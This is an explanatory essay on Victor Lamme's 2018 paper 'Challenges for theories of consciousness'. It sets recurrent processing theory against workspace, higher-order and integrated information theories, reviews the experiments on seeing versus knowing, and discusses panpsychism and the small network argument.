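# Victor Lamme's 2018 paper "Challenges for theories of consciousness" and Lamme's position on integrated information theory

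## The 2018 paper and the theories it discusses

The brain regulates breathing and adjusts the pupils without any accompanying experience, but some of its other activity accompanies experiences such as seeing a red apple or feeling a toothache. Neuroscientific theories of consciousness are attempts to explain this difference. Their proponents disagree about the brain mechanism and about what should count as a conscious state.

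Victor Lamme, a Dutch neuroscientist at the University of Amsterdam, reviewed this argument in *Challenges for theories of consciousness*, a 12-page article in the biology journal *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B* (volume 373, issue 1755, 19 September 2018). One part of the argument is about whether visual consciousness is seeing something or knowing that one sees it, and the other is about panpsychism, the idea that consciousness extends far beyond human beings. Lamme was also a party to the dispute, since one of the theories in question, recurrent processing theory, is his own.

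The article belongs to a theme issue, "Perceptual consciousness and cognitive access", about a problem in how researchers study consciousness. Most experiments depend on volunteers reporting their experience, for example by pressing a button or saying "I saw it". If experience and the ability to report it depend on separate brain mechanisms, comparing "seen" with "unseen" trials will mix the two up. Aarhus University, in its description of the theme issue, presents this as the central problem of consciousness research. In the list of contents, Lamme's article follows Lionel Naccache's "Why and how access consciousness can account for phenomenal consciousness", whose thesis is nearly the opposite.

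### Seeing and knowing

The two terms in Naccache's title, phenomenal and access consciousness, come from the philosopher Ned Block, who distinguished them in 1995. *Consciousness in the Brain* (2026), a review of current theories, defines phenomenal consciousness as the qualitative, first-person character of experience, or what it is like to see a colour or feel a pain. Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning, decisions, voluntary action and verbal report. Lamme uses "seeing" and "knowing" as shorthand for the two.

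Suppose a woman stands in the doorway of a crowded café, looking for a friend in a green coat. Once she spots the coat, she can wave, walk over or tell the waiter where she wants to sit, so she has access to the information. The green also looks a certain way to her, and that is phenomenal consciousness. She has both for the coat, so nobody needs to choose between them. A row of red cups on the counter is a harder case. Light from the cups also reached her eyes, but she paid them no attention and a minute later cannot say what colour they were. Someone who separates seeing from knowing can say that the cups looked red to her at the time. Someone who thinks that consciousness just is access has to say that they didn't, or that she had only a vague impression of a counter with things on it.

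Dehaene and Naccache, two of the main defenders of the access view, have a category that covers the cups. As the philosopher Ian Phillips explains in *The methodological puzzle*, they sort the information in the nervous system by how accessible it is. Some is permanently inaccessible, some would become conscious if the person attended to it, and a small part is in use at any given moment. On the access view, only the part in use is conscious. Critics reply that information a person could attend to, but does not, may already be phenomenally conscious.

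### Recurrent processing theory

Recurrent processing theory (RPT) grew out of observations about the order of events in the visual system, which Lamme described in *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness* (2006). When a new image reaches the retina, signals pass up through the successive areas of the visual cortex in a one-way feedforward sweep, spending only about 10 milliseconds at each level. Even during the sweep, cells respond selectively to motion, depth and colour, and some to faces. Lamme holds that no experience accompanies the sweep, however far into the brain it travels, and that experience needs recurrent processing, in which higher areas send signals back to lower ones and cells within an area also exchange signals. A cell that responds to faces can then interact with cells that respond to the outline, colour and position of a particular face.

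In 2006 Lamme treated the view that recurrence is necessary for experience as increasingly accepted, but he thought it much harder to say whether recurrence is also sufficient. He later answered that it probably is, even when the recurrent exchange stays within the visual areas. He gives this answer in *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper that followed a public debate in 2022 and in which proponents of five rival theories each wrote a section. He cites his 2018 work for the claim.

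In his section, Lamme sorts visual processing along two independent axes. The first is how far signals go. They may stay in the visual areas or continue to frontal regions that handle cognition and action, and attention determines how far they go. The second is whether signals only move forward or also travel back. Combining the two axes gives four stages.

| | Feedforward only | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|
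| **Shallow** (visual areas) | Stage 1: cells extract features such as motion, colour and orientation, within about 100 milliseconds. Unconscious. | Stage 3: higher and lower visual areas exchange signals, which groups features into objects and separates figure from background. Phenomenal consciousness, or "seeing". |
| **Deep** (as far as frontal areas) | Stage 2: the sweep reaches frontal motor areas at about 200 milliseconds and can prepare or hold back an action. Unconscious. | Stage 4: the exchange spreads through the whole brain and allows working memory, recognition and report. Access consciousness, or "knowing". |

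Stages 2 and 3 begin at about the same moment, so the numbering is not strictly chronological. Stage 2 is important to Lamme's case because, if a signal can reach the frontal cortex and restrain a movement while the person remains unaware of the signal, then reaching the frontal cortex cannot be what makes processing conscious. In the café example, the friend's coat reaches stage 4. On Lamme's view, the red cups may reach stage 3, in which case the woman saw them as red but could not say so afterwards.

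Lamme places experience at stage 3 and regards stage 4 as the point where a person becomes able to use and report it. He thinks the main advantage of this arrangement is that it treats consciousness as a separate dimension from attention and cognition. This advantage doesn't settle whether experiments with hidden and unattended images support his view.

### Workspace and higher-order theories

Global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), which Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues proposed in 1998, places consciousness at stage 4. It holds that information becomes conscious when a widely distributed set of neurons with long connections selects it, amplifies it and broadcasts it across the brain, so that systems for memory, speech and action can all use it. The broadcast starts with "ignition", a sudden and disproportionate rise in activity. Dehaene (2026) still teaches that late ignition is the signature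 of conscious access.

According to all higher-order theories (HOT), a representation of something in the world, such as a red apple, produces an experience only if the brain also monitors or represents its own state of perceiving the apple. Defenders of these theories disagree about how much this second representation contains. Some think it tracks only how reliable the original perception is, while others think it fixes the whole content of the experience.

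Lamme finds a phenomenal experience at stage 3, but a defender of GNWT would call the same state preconscious and a defender of HOT might call it unconscious. In Mudrik and colleagues, Lamme concedes that the debate then becomes "almost a matter of taste", because the answer depends on which criterion of consciousness one starts with. He therefore asks which theory best explains the features of conscious vision, above all that people see one unified scene although some 30 to 40 visual areas process different aspects of it.

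### Integrated information theory

Proponents of the theories above start from the brain and look for the activities that go along with experience. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, who developed integrated information theory (IIT), instead starts from experience and asks what a physical system would have to be like to account for it. *Integrated Information Theory* (Tononi and Boly, 2025) presents the current version, whose mathematics dates largely from 2023 and later, so some of the detail below is newer than Lamme's review.

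Integrated information theory starts from five axioms, properties that its proponents hold to be true of every conceivable experience. Anyone is supposed to be able to confirm them by introspection. Each axiom has a matching postulate, which turns the property into a requirement on a physical system.

| Property | Axiom, about experience | Postulate, about the physical system |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | An experience exists for the one who has it. | The system must have causes and effects within itself. |
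| Information | An experience is specific: it is this one and no other. | In its current state, the system must select one specific cause and one specific effect. |
| Integration | An experience is a whole. The left and right halves of a room do not come as two experiences. | The system must act on itself as a whole that separate parts could not replace. |
| Exclusion | An experience is definite. It contains what it contains, no less and no more. | The system must consist of a definite set of units with a border. |
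| Composition | An experience has a structure, such as a hand lying on a book. | Subsets of the units must have causes and effects of their own, and these can overlap. |

Tononi and Boly use "physical" in a narrow sense. A thing exists physically if it can "take and make a difference", that is, if other things can affect it and it can affect them. An investigator could in principle put a system into each of its possible states and record which states follow, and how often, in a table of probabilities. All the later calculations use this table.

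The next step is to find which units belong together. For each candidate set of units, one finds the cut into parts that makes the least difference to the causes and effects the set specifies. The information this cut destroys is the set's integrated information, φₛ. A set made up of two unconnected halves has a φₛ of zero, because separating them loses no information. One then compares overlapping sets. The set with the highest φₛ is a "complex", and it excludes the sets that overlap with it. This is why, on IIT, a person whose consciousness belongs to the relevant part of the cortex does not have additional consciousnesses for the left half of that part or for the brain and body together.

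Once the complex is known, the composition postulate applies. Each subset of units that has an irreducible cause and effect within the complex counts as a "distinction", with its own value φ_d. Where the causes or effects of distinctions overlap, they form a "relation", with a value φ_r. Φ, or "big phi", is the sum of all these values:

Φ = Σφ_d + Σφ_r

φₛ determines which set of units is conscious, and Φ measures how much consciousness that set has. The character of an experience, such as the way space feels extended, corresponds to the arrangement of the distinctions and relations. Tononi and Boly call this correspondence an explanatory identity, and they claim that the structure accounts for every property of the experience "with no additional ingredients".

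Φ is very hard to calculate. A complex of *n* two-state units can have up to 2ⁿ − 1 distinctions and up to 2^(2ⁿ − 1) − 1 relations. Three units allow up to 7 distinctions and 127 relations. Ten units allow up to 1,023 distinctions, and the limit on relations is 308 digits long. Nobody has computed Φ for a brain or any other real physical system, and empirical work relies on rougher stand-ins.

Integrated information theory makes qualitative predictions about anatomy. Much of the cortex towards the back of the head has dense, grid-like connections, which should support a large complex with high Φ. The cerebellum consists of fairly separate modules, so it should break up into many small systems, each with very little Φ. That would explain why the cerebellum seems to contribute nothing directly to consciousness.

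Lamme groups IIT with his own theory, RPT, as "back of the head" theories because neither requires the frontal cortex for visual experience. But RPT requires signals to actually travel back and forth, whereas in IIT experience depends on the power of the units to affect one another, and even neurons that are currently silent can contribute. Lamme also describes RPT as a form of functionalism, the view that a mental state depends on what a system does, while Tononi and Boly deny that experience is a function or a computation. They infer that a present-day computer could do everything a person does and still experience nothing.

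### Panpsychism

In the abstract of *Challenges for theories of consciousness*, Lamme uses the word panpsychism for the notion that "all beings or even lifeless objects have conscious experience". This definition covers claims of very different strength.

One view is that all animals are conscious. In *Is Consciousness Universal?*, published in Scientific American, the neuroscientist Christof Koch recalls reaching something like this view by reflecting that the same principle of consciousness must hold for dogs as for people, and by extension for other animals. A person can believe this and still think that consciousness requires a nervous system. RPT is compatible with such a view, since Mudrik and colleagues, in their comparison of theories, allow that other animals, even insects, might share its basic mechanism. The claim that all living beings are conscious goes further, because it includes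 plants and bacteria.

The claim that all matter is conscious is much stronger, and someone can accept that insects are conscious without accepting it. Koch gives the traditional meaning of panpsychism as the view that mind is found everywhere, so that even a stone or a grain of sand has some trace of it. IIT fits neither description neatly. Tononi and Boly think that apples, tables and planets probably do not exist for themselves and so have no experience. But they do not mention life or neurons in their postulates, and they expect matter to contain a multitude of tiny complexes, which they say "would not be conscious in any meaningful way".

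In his review, Lamme asks two questions about all these theories. The first is whether visual consciousness is seeing or knowing that one sees, and whether this can be settled when the debate seems to have reached a stalemate. The second is whether to accept a high degree of panpsychism, if many theories imply it, or whether the theories lack an ingredient that would set a lower limit on which beings and devices are conscious.

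## Seeing or knowing: what the experiments show

Lamme thinks that people see more than they know they see. On this view, the woman in the café saw the cups as red even though she could not name their colour a minute later. Lamme (2020), in *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing*, gives a compact version of the case, which comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Recurrent activity in the visual cortex goes along with seeing. It occurs when a stimulus is visible and disappears when masking or anaesthesia makes the stimulus invisible.
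2. The same activity continues when people fail to report a stimulus only because their attention was elsewhere.
3. Recurrent activity explains why people see unified objects and not scattered features. Attention, access and report do not explain this.
4. So people probably do see the stimuli they fail to attend to, and seeing does not require knowing.

The first two premises do not establish the conclusion. A defender of GNWT can accept both and still hold that consciousness begins only when the signal reaches the workspace, with recurrence in the visual cortex as an earlier step. Lamme needs the premise about unity to conclude that the activity that continues without attention is the experience. The argument is therefore an inference to the best explanation, and it depends on how well the rival theories explain the same facts.

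### Figure and ground in monkeys

Much of the evidence for the first premise comes from one kind of display, a square patch of short lines tilted one way on a background of lines tilted the other way. People see a square lying on a surface. Each cell in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, responds to only a tiny part of the display. The lines in that part can be the same whether they belong to the square or to the background.

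According to *Need for cross-level iterative re-entry in models of visual processing*, V1 cells respond to the orientation of the lines about 40 milliseconds after the display appears. Some 40 milliseconds later the same cells respond to the edges of the square, and after roughly another 40 they distinguish the whole square from the background. When experimenters removed higher visual areas, the responses to lines and edges remained but the figure-ground signal disappeared. That signal seems to depend on feedback to V1 from higher areas, which is why Lamme treats it as a marker of recurrent processing.

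Lamme, Zipser and Spekreijse recorded this signal through electrodes in the V1 of awake monkeys, then again under anaesthesia. *Figure-ground activity in primary visual cortex is suppressed by anesthesia* (1998) reports that the figure-ground signal disappeared under anaesthesia, while the cells remained as selective for local features as before. This fits the idea that the feedforward sweep is unconscious. But an anaesthetised monkey has lost access as well as experience, so the result can't show which of the two the signal is linked to. The drug may also weaken feedback directly. *Population coding of figure and ground in natural image patches* describes weak figure-ground signals in a higher visual area, V4, of monkeys given fentanyl, which relieves pain without removing consciousness. The 1998 study used isoflurane, which does remove it. The two experiments differ in both drug and brain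 area, so they don't conflict, but neither shows whether the signal disappeared because the animals lost consciousness.

Supèr, Spekreijse and Lamme avoided this problem in 2001 by comparing trials in awake monkeys, which had to move their eyes to the figure. When the monkeys failed to do so, V1 still responded to the lines, but the later figure-ground signal was missing. This is better evidence that the signal is linked to visibility. An eye movement is still a form of report, though, and a monkey that saw the square without having access to what it saw would also have failed to look. The result is also slightly hard to reconcile with the second premise. If figure-ground signals survive inattention, the signal should have been present whenever a monkey missed the figure through a lapse of attention. Lamme has to suppose that the monkeys missed the figures because they really did not see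 them.

In a 2018 study in *Science*, van Vugt and colleagues obtained a result that fits GNWT better. Monkeys reported whether a faint dot had appeared, and their frontal cortex showed strong, sustained activity only for the dots they reported. Information about a faint dot could be lost at successive stages between the visual and frontal cortex. A defender of Lamme can answer that the monkeys did not see dots whose signals faded early, within the visual cortex, but saw some of the other unreported dots without having access to them. This reply fits the recordings, but it would also fit almost any other recordings of this kind.

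### Masking and inattention

Masking and inattention both prevent people from reporting a stimulus, but Lamme's argument depends on treating them differently. To mask an image, an experimenter flashes another pattern immediately after it. In *The mammals and fish of consciousness*, part of a 2015 essay, Lamme argues that a masked image is truly invisible. He reasons that the participant is attending to the right place and is ready to press a button, so no failure of attention or memory could have kept them from reporting an experience.

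Inattention is different because there is an obvious obstacle to report. In the attentional blink, people who have just detected one target in a rapid stream of images often miss a second target that follows a few hundred milliseconds later. They could have reported the second target if the first had not occupied them, so Lamme classes it as potentially visible.

Fahrenfort, van Leeuwen and colleagues compared the two manipulations in a single experiment with 11 participants (*Perceptual integration without conscious access*, 2016; journal version 2017). They used Kanizsa figures, made of several "Pac-Man" shapes with their mouths lined up so that people see a bright triangle, square or pentagon that is not physically there. The illusion depends on combining the separate shapes. Each figure had a control made of similar shapes that produced no illusion.

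Participants watched a stream of red distractors containing two black targets and then said whether each target had contained an illusory surface. The second target came either 300 milliseconds after the first, within the attentional blink, or at least 600 milliseconds after it. A strong mask followed the second target on half the trials. Fahrenfort and colleagues scored accuracy as the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, so guessing gives 0 and perfect performance gives 1. Accuracy for the first target was 0.90. Masking and the blink each reduced accuracy for the second target.

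The team also trained a statistical classifier to tell from electrical activity at the scalp whether a participant had viewed a Kanizsa figure or a control. The training data came from a separate task in which participants did not have to judge whether a surface was present. The classifier worked best about 264 milliseconds after a target appeared, using signals from the back of the head. Masking greatly reduced its performance at that moment (p < .001), but the attentional blink had no significant effect (p = .172). The classifier could still detect differences in contrast between masked images at about 90 milliseconds, so masking had not eliminated all processing.

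A second peak, at about 406 milliseconds, closely tracked the participants' answers and shrank under both masking and the attentional blink. It resembled the P300, a brain wave that many researchers associate with conscious access. Fahrenfort and colleagues conclude that the visual cortex assembles the figure first and that access comes later, if at all.

Strong masks impaired the participants' answers far more than the blink did, so the classifier might have been too crude to detect the smaller loss caused by the blink. To test this, the team ran a control experiment on six of the participants with masks just strong enough to match the effect of the blink. With these masks the classifier's performance did fall (p = .012), so it could detect a loss of that size.

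The study supports the view that perceptual integration largely survives inattention, but it does not show that inattention leaves the early signal untouched. The sample was small, and a non-significant difference does not establish that two conditions are equal. When the team trained the classifier on responses to the first target instead, the blink did reduce its performance at 264 milliseconds (p = .017), although by less than it reduced the accuracy of the answers.

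An earlier brain-imaging experiment by Vandenbroucke, Fahrenfort, Sligte and Lamme, *Seeing without knowing* (2014), had suggested the same thing. According to Lamme, it found the same neural representation of a Kanizsa figure whether or not people attended to it and reported it. But the participants answered questions only after the scan, and Fahrenfort and colleagues point out that the participants might have been aware of the figures during the scan and then forgotten them.

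Lionel Naccache, whose article appeared beside Lamme's in the 2018 theme issue, can accept all of these measurements. He argues that access can account for phenomenal consciousness, so there is no separate layer of experience that could include an unreported figure. On his view, the visual cortex may well have built a representation of a triangle during the attentional blink, but the person did not experience one. The experiments show how far processing gets without access, and the two sides disagree about whether to call that processing conscious.

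### Cues that arrive after the picture

More evidence comes from change blindness, people's tendency to miss large differences between two pictures shown with a short gap between them. Landman, Spekreijse and Lamme reported in 2003 that people detect changes much better if a cue marks the relevant item during the gap. A cue shown after the second picture appeared did not help. This suggests that a detailed record of the first picture persists during the gap and that the second picture overwrites it.

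Phillips (2018), in *The methodological puzzle of phenomenal consciousness*, describes a later version from Lamme's group. Participants viewed a set of tilted rectangles for 250 milliseconds. In one condition, a cue picked out one rectangle one second after the display had disappeared, and participants then judged whether its tilt had changed in a second display. Their performance implied that they had retained about 10 rectangles. When the cue came only after the second display had appeared, the estimate was just under six, which is taken as a measure of ordinary working memory. Lamme's group takes the difference as evidence of a large but fragile memory whose contents people experience, even though most of them never become available for report.

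Phillips's general reply to arguments of this kind is to accept that the brain stores the information, here some 10 rectangles held briefly, but deny that all of it is conscious. Cohen and Dennett, for example, hold that the rectangles remain unconscious until the cue draws attention to one of them. Phillips suggests that a rectangle might never become conscious at all. The stored trace could just make the later rectangle feel familiar or unfamiliar, which would be enough to answer the question.

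The Amsterdam group tried to close this gap by asking people how confident they were. Confidence matched accuracy about equally well for fragile memory and working memory, which the group took to mean that fragile memories are conscious. Phillips replies that participants rated their confidence only for rectangles that a cue had already made available. The ratings therefore provide no evidence about the uncued rectangles, which are the ones in dispute.

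### Can anyone test for experience without access?

These replies return to the problem behind the whole theme issue, which is that experiments depend on report. What people say and do is the evidence for both consciousness and access, so every clear case of consciousness is also a clear case of access, and it is hard to see how the data could ever reveal one without the other.

Phillips calls the disputed claim the access hypothesis. It states that a state is conscious only if its content is available to the person, without further processing, for a wide range of tasks such as reporting, reasoning and acting. He does not defend this hypothesis, and he applies the same approach to experiments that seem to support it. Sergent and colleagues found that a cue arriving up to 400 milliseconds after a faint image made people less likely to say that they had seen nothing. They concluded that late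 attention can trigger an experience that would not otherwise have occurred. But someone on Lamme's side can reply that the experience had already occurred and the cue kept it from being lost before the person could report it.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea has proposed solving this problem by treating consciousness as a natural kind, as chemists treat water. Researchers would collect many possible signs of consciousness and look for groups of signs that reliably occur together. If they found two groups, one might correspond to experience and the other to access. Phillips objects that a defender of GNWT would assign the first group to preconscious processing and the second to experience and access together. He concludes that researchers don't know whether consciousness requires cognition and "do not know how to find out".

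His argument is persuasive against any single experiment, but it doesn't show that the question is meaningless, and he explicitly declines to say that it lies beyond science. Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same observations by asking which explains more. Lamme's third premise is an attempt to do that.

### The front of the brain

Other experiments measure which brain activity remains when participants don't have to report what they see. Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025) review these "no-report" experiments in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. Without a report, activity in the prefrontal cortex usually drops a lot, while activity in the sensory areas changes little. This is a problem for the claim that consciousness needs a broadcast across the whole brain. But most of the studies still find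 some link between conscious vision and smaller parts of the prefrontal cortex, such as the inferior frontal cortex, which counts against Lamme's position that sensory areas are sufficient by themselves.

The largest recent test compared the predictions of IIT and GNWT. The Cogitate Consortium, which included supporters of both theories, published it in *Nature* in 2025. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects and other images for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds while the team recorded their brain activity with three methods. IIT predicted activity at the back of the brain that lasted as long as the image. GNWT predicted a brief ignition in frontal and parietal areas when the image appeared and another when it vanished.

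Each theory passed part of the test. Activity at the back of the brain tracked the duration of the image, and the ignition occurred at the start but was largely absent at the end. The consortium also did not find the sustained synchronisation between posterior areas that IIT had predicted. The result bears on Lamme's view only indirectly, because RPT was not one of the theories under test. Activity that lasts as long as the image is consistent with any theory that places experience in the sensory areas. Participants could also see all the images clearly, so they had both experience and access throughout, and the experiment could not separate the two.

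Based on findings like these, Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues propose a compromise in which phenomenal character and access are both necessary for consciousness. They think Block was mistaken to treat them as two types of consciousness. In their view, a representation must have the right format to feel like something, and some mechanism must also make it available to the rest of the system. They compare this to colour vision, where two rival nineteenth-century theories turned out to describe successive stages of one process. Lamme's perceptual organisation might supply the format, and Dehaene's broadcast might provide the access.

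This is a sensible way to divide the research, but it settles the question of seeing versus knowing against Lamme by definition, because it counts any content without access as unconscious. Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues see an advantage in no longer having to distinguish unaccessed experience from unconscious processing. Lamme could fairly answer that two things may differ even if they are hard to tell apart. The evidence from the prefrontal cortex challenges him more seriously than the new definition does. In *A new low*, Kozuch observes that theories like Lamme's have lost support partly because of contrary evidence, but he adds that rival theories now face problems too.

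### Why Lamme speaks of a stalemate

Two years after describing the stalemate in *Challenges for theories of consciousness*, Lamme argued that it arises because every measure of consciousness depends in some way on a report. If researchers define a conscious stimulus as one that people can report, their definition already includes attention, access and the monitoring of one's own performance. They will inevitably find that these accompany consciousness, and researchers who reject the definition will not accept the result.

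There is some evidence that method does influence the outcome in this way. In their comparison of five theories, Mudrik and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Yaron and colleagues, who could predict which theory an experiment would support from its methodological choices alone. Mudrik and colleagues also write that the main challenge for RPT is that it departs from introspection and report as the "gold standard" of evidence.

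Lamme proposes setting aside the functions that come with the definition and asking which visual functions change when a stimulus becomes visible. Feature extraction and categorisation stay the same, since cells respond selectively to faces even under anaesthesia. Perceptual organisation changes, and it brings the unity of a consciously seen face, which RPT attributes to recurrent signals. The change in the brain thus matches a change in experience. Lamme argues that HOT cannot explain this unity, because the features are already combined before any higher-order representation occurs. GNWT does offer a kind of integration, and Lamme cites Naccache's idea that the workspace combines vision with other senses, emotions and plans for action. Lamme thinks this integration happens too late to explain how a face comes to look like one thing.

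The proposal improves on exchanging definitions because theorists can at least compare explanations, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that some integration may occur without any experience. Lamme notes that people with blindsight, who respond to things in a part of the visual field where they report seeing nothing, can perceive a Kanizsa figure when one of its parts falls in the blind area. Experiments that suppress an image by showing a conflicting one to the other eye have given mixed results on whether the illusion survives. He concludes that some inference happens unconsciously and that only the organisation of a whole scene into figure and ground clearly requires visibility, which makes the boundary less sharp than the argument needs.

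The other weakness is that the choice of what to explain favours some theories from the start. In the comparison of five theories, the list for RPT includes perceptual organisation, integration and richness. The list for GNWT includes the experience of knowing that one has just made an error and the delays in awareness during the attentional blink. Each theory does best on its own list. Lamme limits his case to vision and says he has a "hard time" seeing how intention and agency would help to explain seeing, as opposed to knowing or wanting. Someone who thinks availability to a subject is part of seeing will not accept that limit.

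### What contrasts between seen and unseen stimuli can show

Most of these experiments compare brain activity when someone sees a stimulus with activity when they do not. The comparison is most useful for ruling processes out, because a process that runs normally while a person is certainly not seeing the stimulus is not sufficient for seeing it. Lamme can therefore exclude the detection of edges, colours and motion, and the categorisation of faces, as sufficient for seeing, and researchers on both sides can agree.

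Identifying the process that produces the experience is much harder. Activity that appears only on "seen" trials might be the experience itself, a precondition for it, or a consequence of it, such as preparing an answer. Sometimes the link with consciousness turns out to be weaker than it looked. Researchers once connected changes in early visual areas during binocular rivalry, in which each eye receives a different image, directly with conscious perception. But *Continuous flash suppression responses in mouse visual cortex* describes similar suppression in 127 cells of five anaesthetised mice, which presumably saw nothing.

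A contrast also hides whatever is equally active in both conditions. Phillips makes this point about an experiment by Frässle and colleagues, who tracked rivalry through eye movements and pupil size so that participants did not have to report what they saw. To isolate the activity that causes a switch from one image to the other, they subtracted activity during a replay in which the image on the screen really changed. But people are conscious of the image during the replay too. If the frontal cortex contributes equally to both experiences, the subtraction removes its contribution, and the result looks the same as if it had played no part.

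Inattention experiments have a further problem, because the experimenter has to decide which trials count as unseen before comparing them with seen trials. If one researcher classes the missed targets in an attentional blink as unseen, the early signal in the visual cortex is not sufficient for experience, since it occurs on both seen and unseen trials. The later signal, which tracks the participants' answers, becomes the better candidate. If another researcher classes the same targets as seen but not accessed, then on the same recordings the early signal becomes the candidate for experience and the later one a mark of access.

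## The theoretical argument: panpsychism and the missing ingredient

Experiments with volunteers can show which brain activity accompanies seeing in people. If that activity is sufficient for seeing, then anything else with the same kind of activity also sees, and that might include a worm, a plant or a circuit board. Lamme therefore examines how much the leading theories require for consciousness, and finds that it is very little.

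### Two neurons and a third

Lamme complains that current models of consciousness are at their core "fairly simple, too simple maybe". Two neurons are enough to show the difference between what RPT treats as unconscious and as conscious processing. The pair is feedforward if only one neuron sends signals to the other, and recurrent if the second also sends signals back. With a third neuron, a recurrent exchange can stay between two of the cells or spread to all three, so recurrence can be "local" or "global". This is the contrast between Lamme's stages 3 and 4, and roughly the one on which GNWT depends.

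Theories that rely on mental functions have the same problem. A programmer can model attention, working memory, feature binding or metacognition (the monitoring of one's own mental states) in a few lines of code. Lamme adds that versions of these functions occur throughout the animal kingdom and perhaps in plants. He concludes that IIT, RPT and GNWT all endorse a form of panpsychism on which all animals and possibly plants are conscious, or at least show the same division into conscious and unconscious processing. A person could accept the weaker claim, agreeing that three neurons technically show this division, and still doubt that they feel anything. Lamme cannot easily take this position himself, because he thinks local recurrence is probably sufficient for experience.

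The argument is weaker against GNWT than against RPT, because a workspace needs many specialised systems to broadcast to, and three neurons contain none. But Dehaene still allows that something much simpler than a brain could be conscious. According to Mudrik and colleagues, he said that a phone would be conscious if its apps could flexibly exchange information to fulfil a goal, instead of running independently as they do now. He regards this as a consequence of the theory rather than an objection to it.

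A more general defence is that nobody meant these theories to apply to isolated circuits. *Fundamental and naturalistic panpsychism*, a blog essay, points out that the theorists work within neuroscience and biology and take the surroundings for granted. A local computer network may broadcast information to all its members, but it lacks a body and sense organs. This is probably what the theorists had in mind, but anyone who gives this defence must still say which parts of the surroundings are necessary for consciousness, and why. Lamme's phrase "missing ingredient" refers to that gap.

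### The small network argument

Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner made a similar argument before Lamme in *Consciousness & the small network argument* (2007). They claimed that every current model of consciousness has conditions that can be met by a tiny network nobody would want to call conscious. Their first example used the same two neurons against Lamme's own theory.

| Proposed basis of consciousness | A small system that has it |
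|---|---|
| Recurrent processing | Two neurons that send signals to each other |
| Synchronised firing | Three interconnected neurons |
| A closed loop of perception and action | A thermostat, modelled as two neurons |
| Competition that settles into a stable, "resonant" state | Seven neurons: three inputs, three competitors and one controller |
| Complexity of the network's internal states | Nine neurons in three weakly linked clusters |

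Herzog and colleagues then considered the obvious repairs. Adding attention does not help, because it takes only one more input from a second small group of cells. Adding cognition does not help either, since a basic calculator is better than most people at finding the square root of 2 and presumably feels nothing. To consider whether size matters, they imagined ten billion neurons in a row, each linked only to its immediate neighbours, and saw no reason to think this row more capable of consciousness than a row of three. They agreed that connectivity must matter, but a theorist then has to say which connectivity is sufficient and why.

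The nine-neuron case concerns a measure that Tononi and Gerald Edelman published in 1998, a forerunner of Φ, so it does not apply directly to current IIT. The argument also assumes that small networks are unconscious, for which Herzog's group offers no evidence. They acknowledge that a theorist can reject this assumption and allow each small network an "almost vanishing" consciousness, a position they attribute to Lamme's 2006 paper. They want to use the small network as a benchmark that any theory should pass, while Lamme is willing to consider that the benchmark might be wrong.

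### Φ for two switches

IIT comes with a formula, so one can work out by hand what it implies for a very small system, such as two isolated switches, A and B. At each tick of a clock, A copies B's previous state and B copies A's. If both are on, the probability that both will be on at the next tick is 1.

To find out whether the pair is more than its parts, replace the signal from A to B with a coin toss. A still comes on, but B now does so only half the time, and the probability of "both on" drops to ½. The loss is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, weighted by the original probability:

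1 × log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1 bit

Blocking the signal from B to A destroys just as much information, and the calculation for causes, which runs backwards in time, gives the same answer. Every way of dividing the pair destroys some information, so φₛ, the integrated information of the pair, is above zero. Each switch also has an irreducible cause and an irreducible effect in the other. That makes two distinctions of 1 bit each, so Φ is at least 2 even without the relations.

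Without the connection from B to A, the system is a one-way chain. A division that blocks only signals from B to A changes nothing, because there are none. It destroys no information, so φₛ is zero and the chain as a whole has no consciousness. The same holds for a chain of a thousand switches, since it can always be divided in a way that blocks only backward signals.

Proponents of IIT therefore agree with Lamme that a purely feedforward system is unconscious, and they must also accept that an isolated pair of switches has some minimal experience. Computer chips contain many similar circuits. For example, a common type of memory cell stores a bit with two inverters, each feeding its output to the other. Whether such a cell would count as a conscious unit depends on how it interacts with the surrounding circuitry, but IIT has no rule that excludes it for being small, lifeless or useless.

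### Lamme's third way

Lamme sees three possible responses. One could reject the theories because they lead to an absurd result, accept panpsychism, or look for a position between the two. He takes the third approach, and suggests that a human being and a fly may both be conscious although their consciousness differs enormously.

This claim is reasonable for flies. A fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons and a person has about 86 billion. RPT allows for conscious insects, and according to the summary by Mudrik and colleagues, the content of experience depends on an animal's senses and nervous system. The comparison also makes the word "panpsychism" much less shocking, since few people find it absurd that an insect might see something.

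But a large difference between two conscious beings does not show where consciousness stops. The two-neuron loop differs from the fly about as much as the fly differs from a person, so by the same reasoning one could call the loop conscious in an even more reduced way. To avoid that conclusion, Lamme needs a condition that the loop fails to meet. The condition also has to work for machines, because the question in *Challenges for theories of consciousness* covers devices.

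RPT needs such a condition even to explain consciousness in humans alone. Mudrik and colleagues explain that some neurons almost certainly keep exchanging signals during deep unconsciousness, as do neurons in the spinal cord, which researchers generally think plays no part in conscious experience. Lamme originally held that feedback had to reach V1, but he has since dropped this requirement, which leaves even less to distinguish conscious from unconscious recurrence.

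### What the missing ingredient could be

Lamme looks for the missing ingredient in neurobiology, and a candidate that recurs in his work is the NMDA receptor, a protein at the junctions between neurons. It responds fully only when the sending cell releases its transmitter while the receiving cell is already active. Feedback from a higher visual area often reaches cells that the feedforward sweep has just activated, so it is well suited to meet both conditions. The receptor then helps strengthen the connection, which is one of the main ways brains learn.

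In 2006 Lamme listed NMDA receptors among his open questions, as one route towards understanding why recurrent processing should produce experience. Meuwese's doctoral thesis from Amsterdam (2014) turned the idea into a hypothesis for experiments in *Consciousness = learning?*: if NMDA receptors mediate recurrent processing, then consciousness in Lamme's sense should play a part in learning. *Recurrent processing theory and the function of consciousness* (2020) describes synaptic plasticity, the lasting change in connections, as Lamme's answer to what makes recurrence special.

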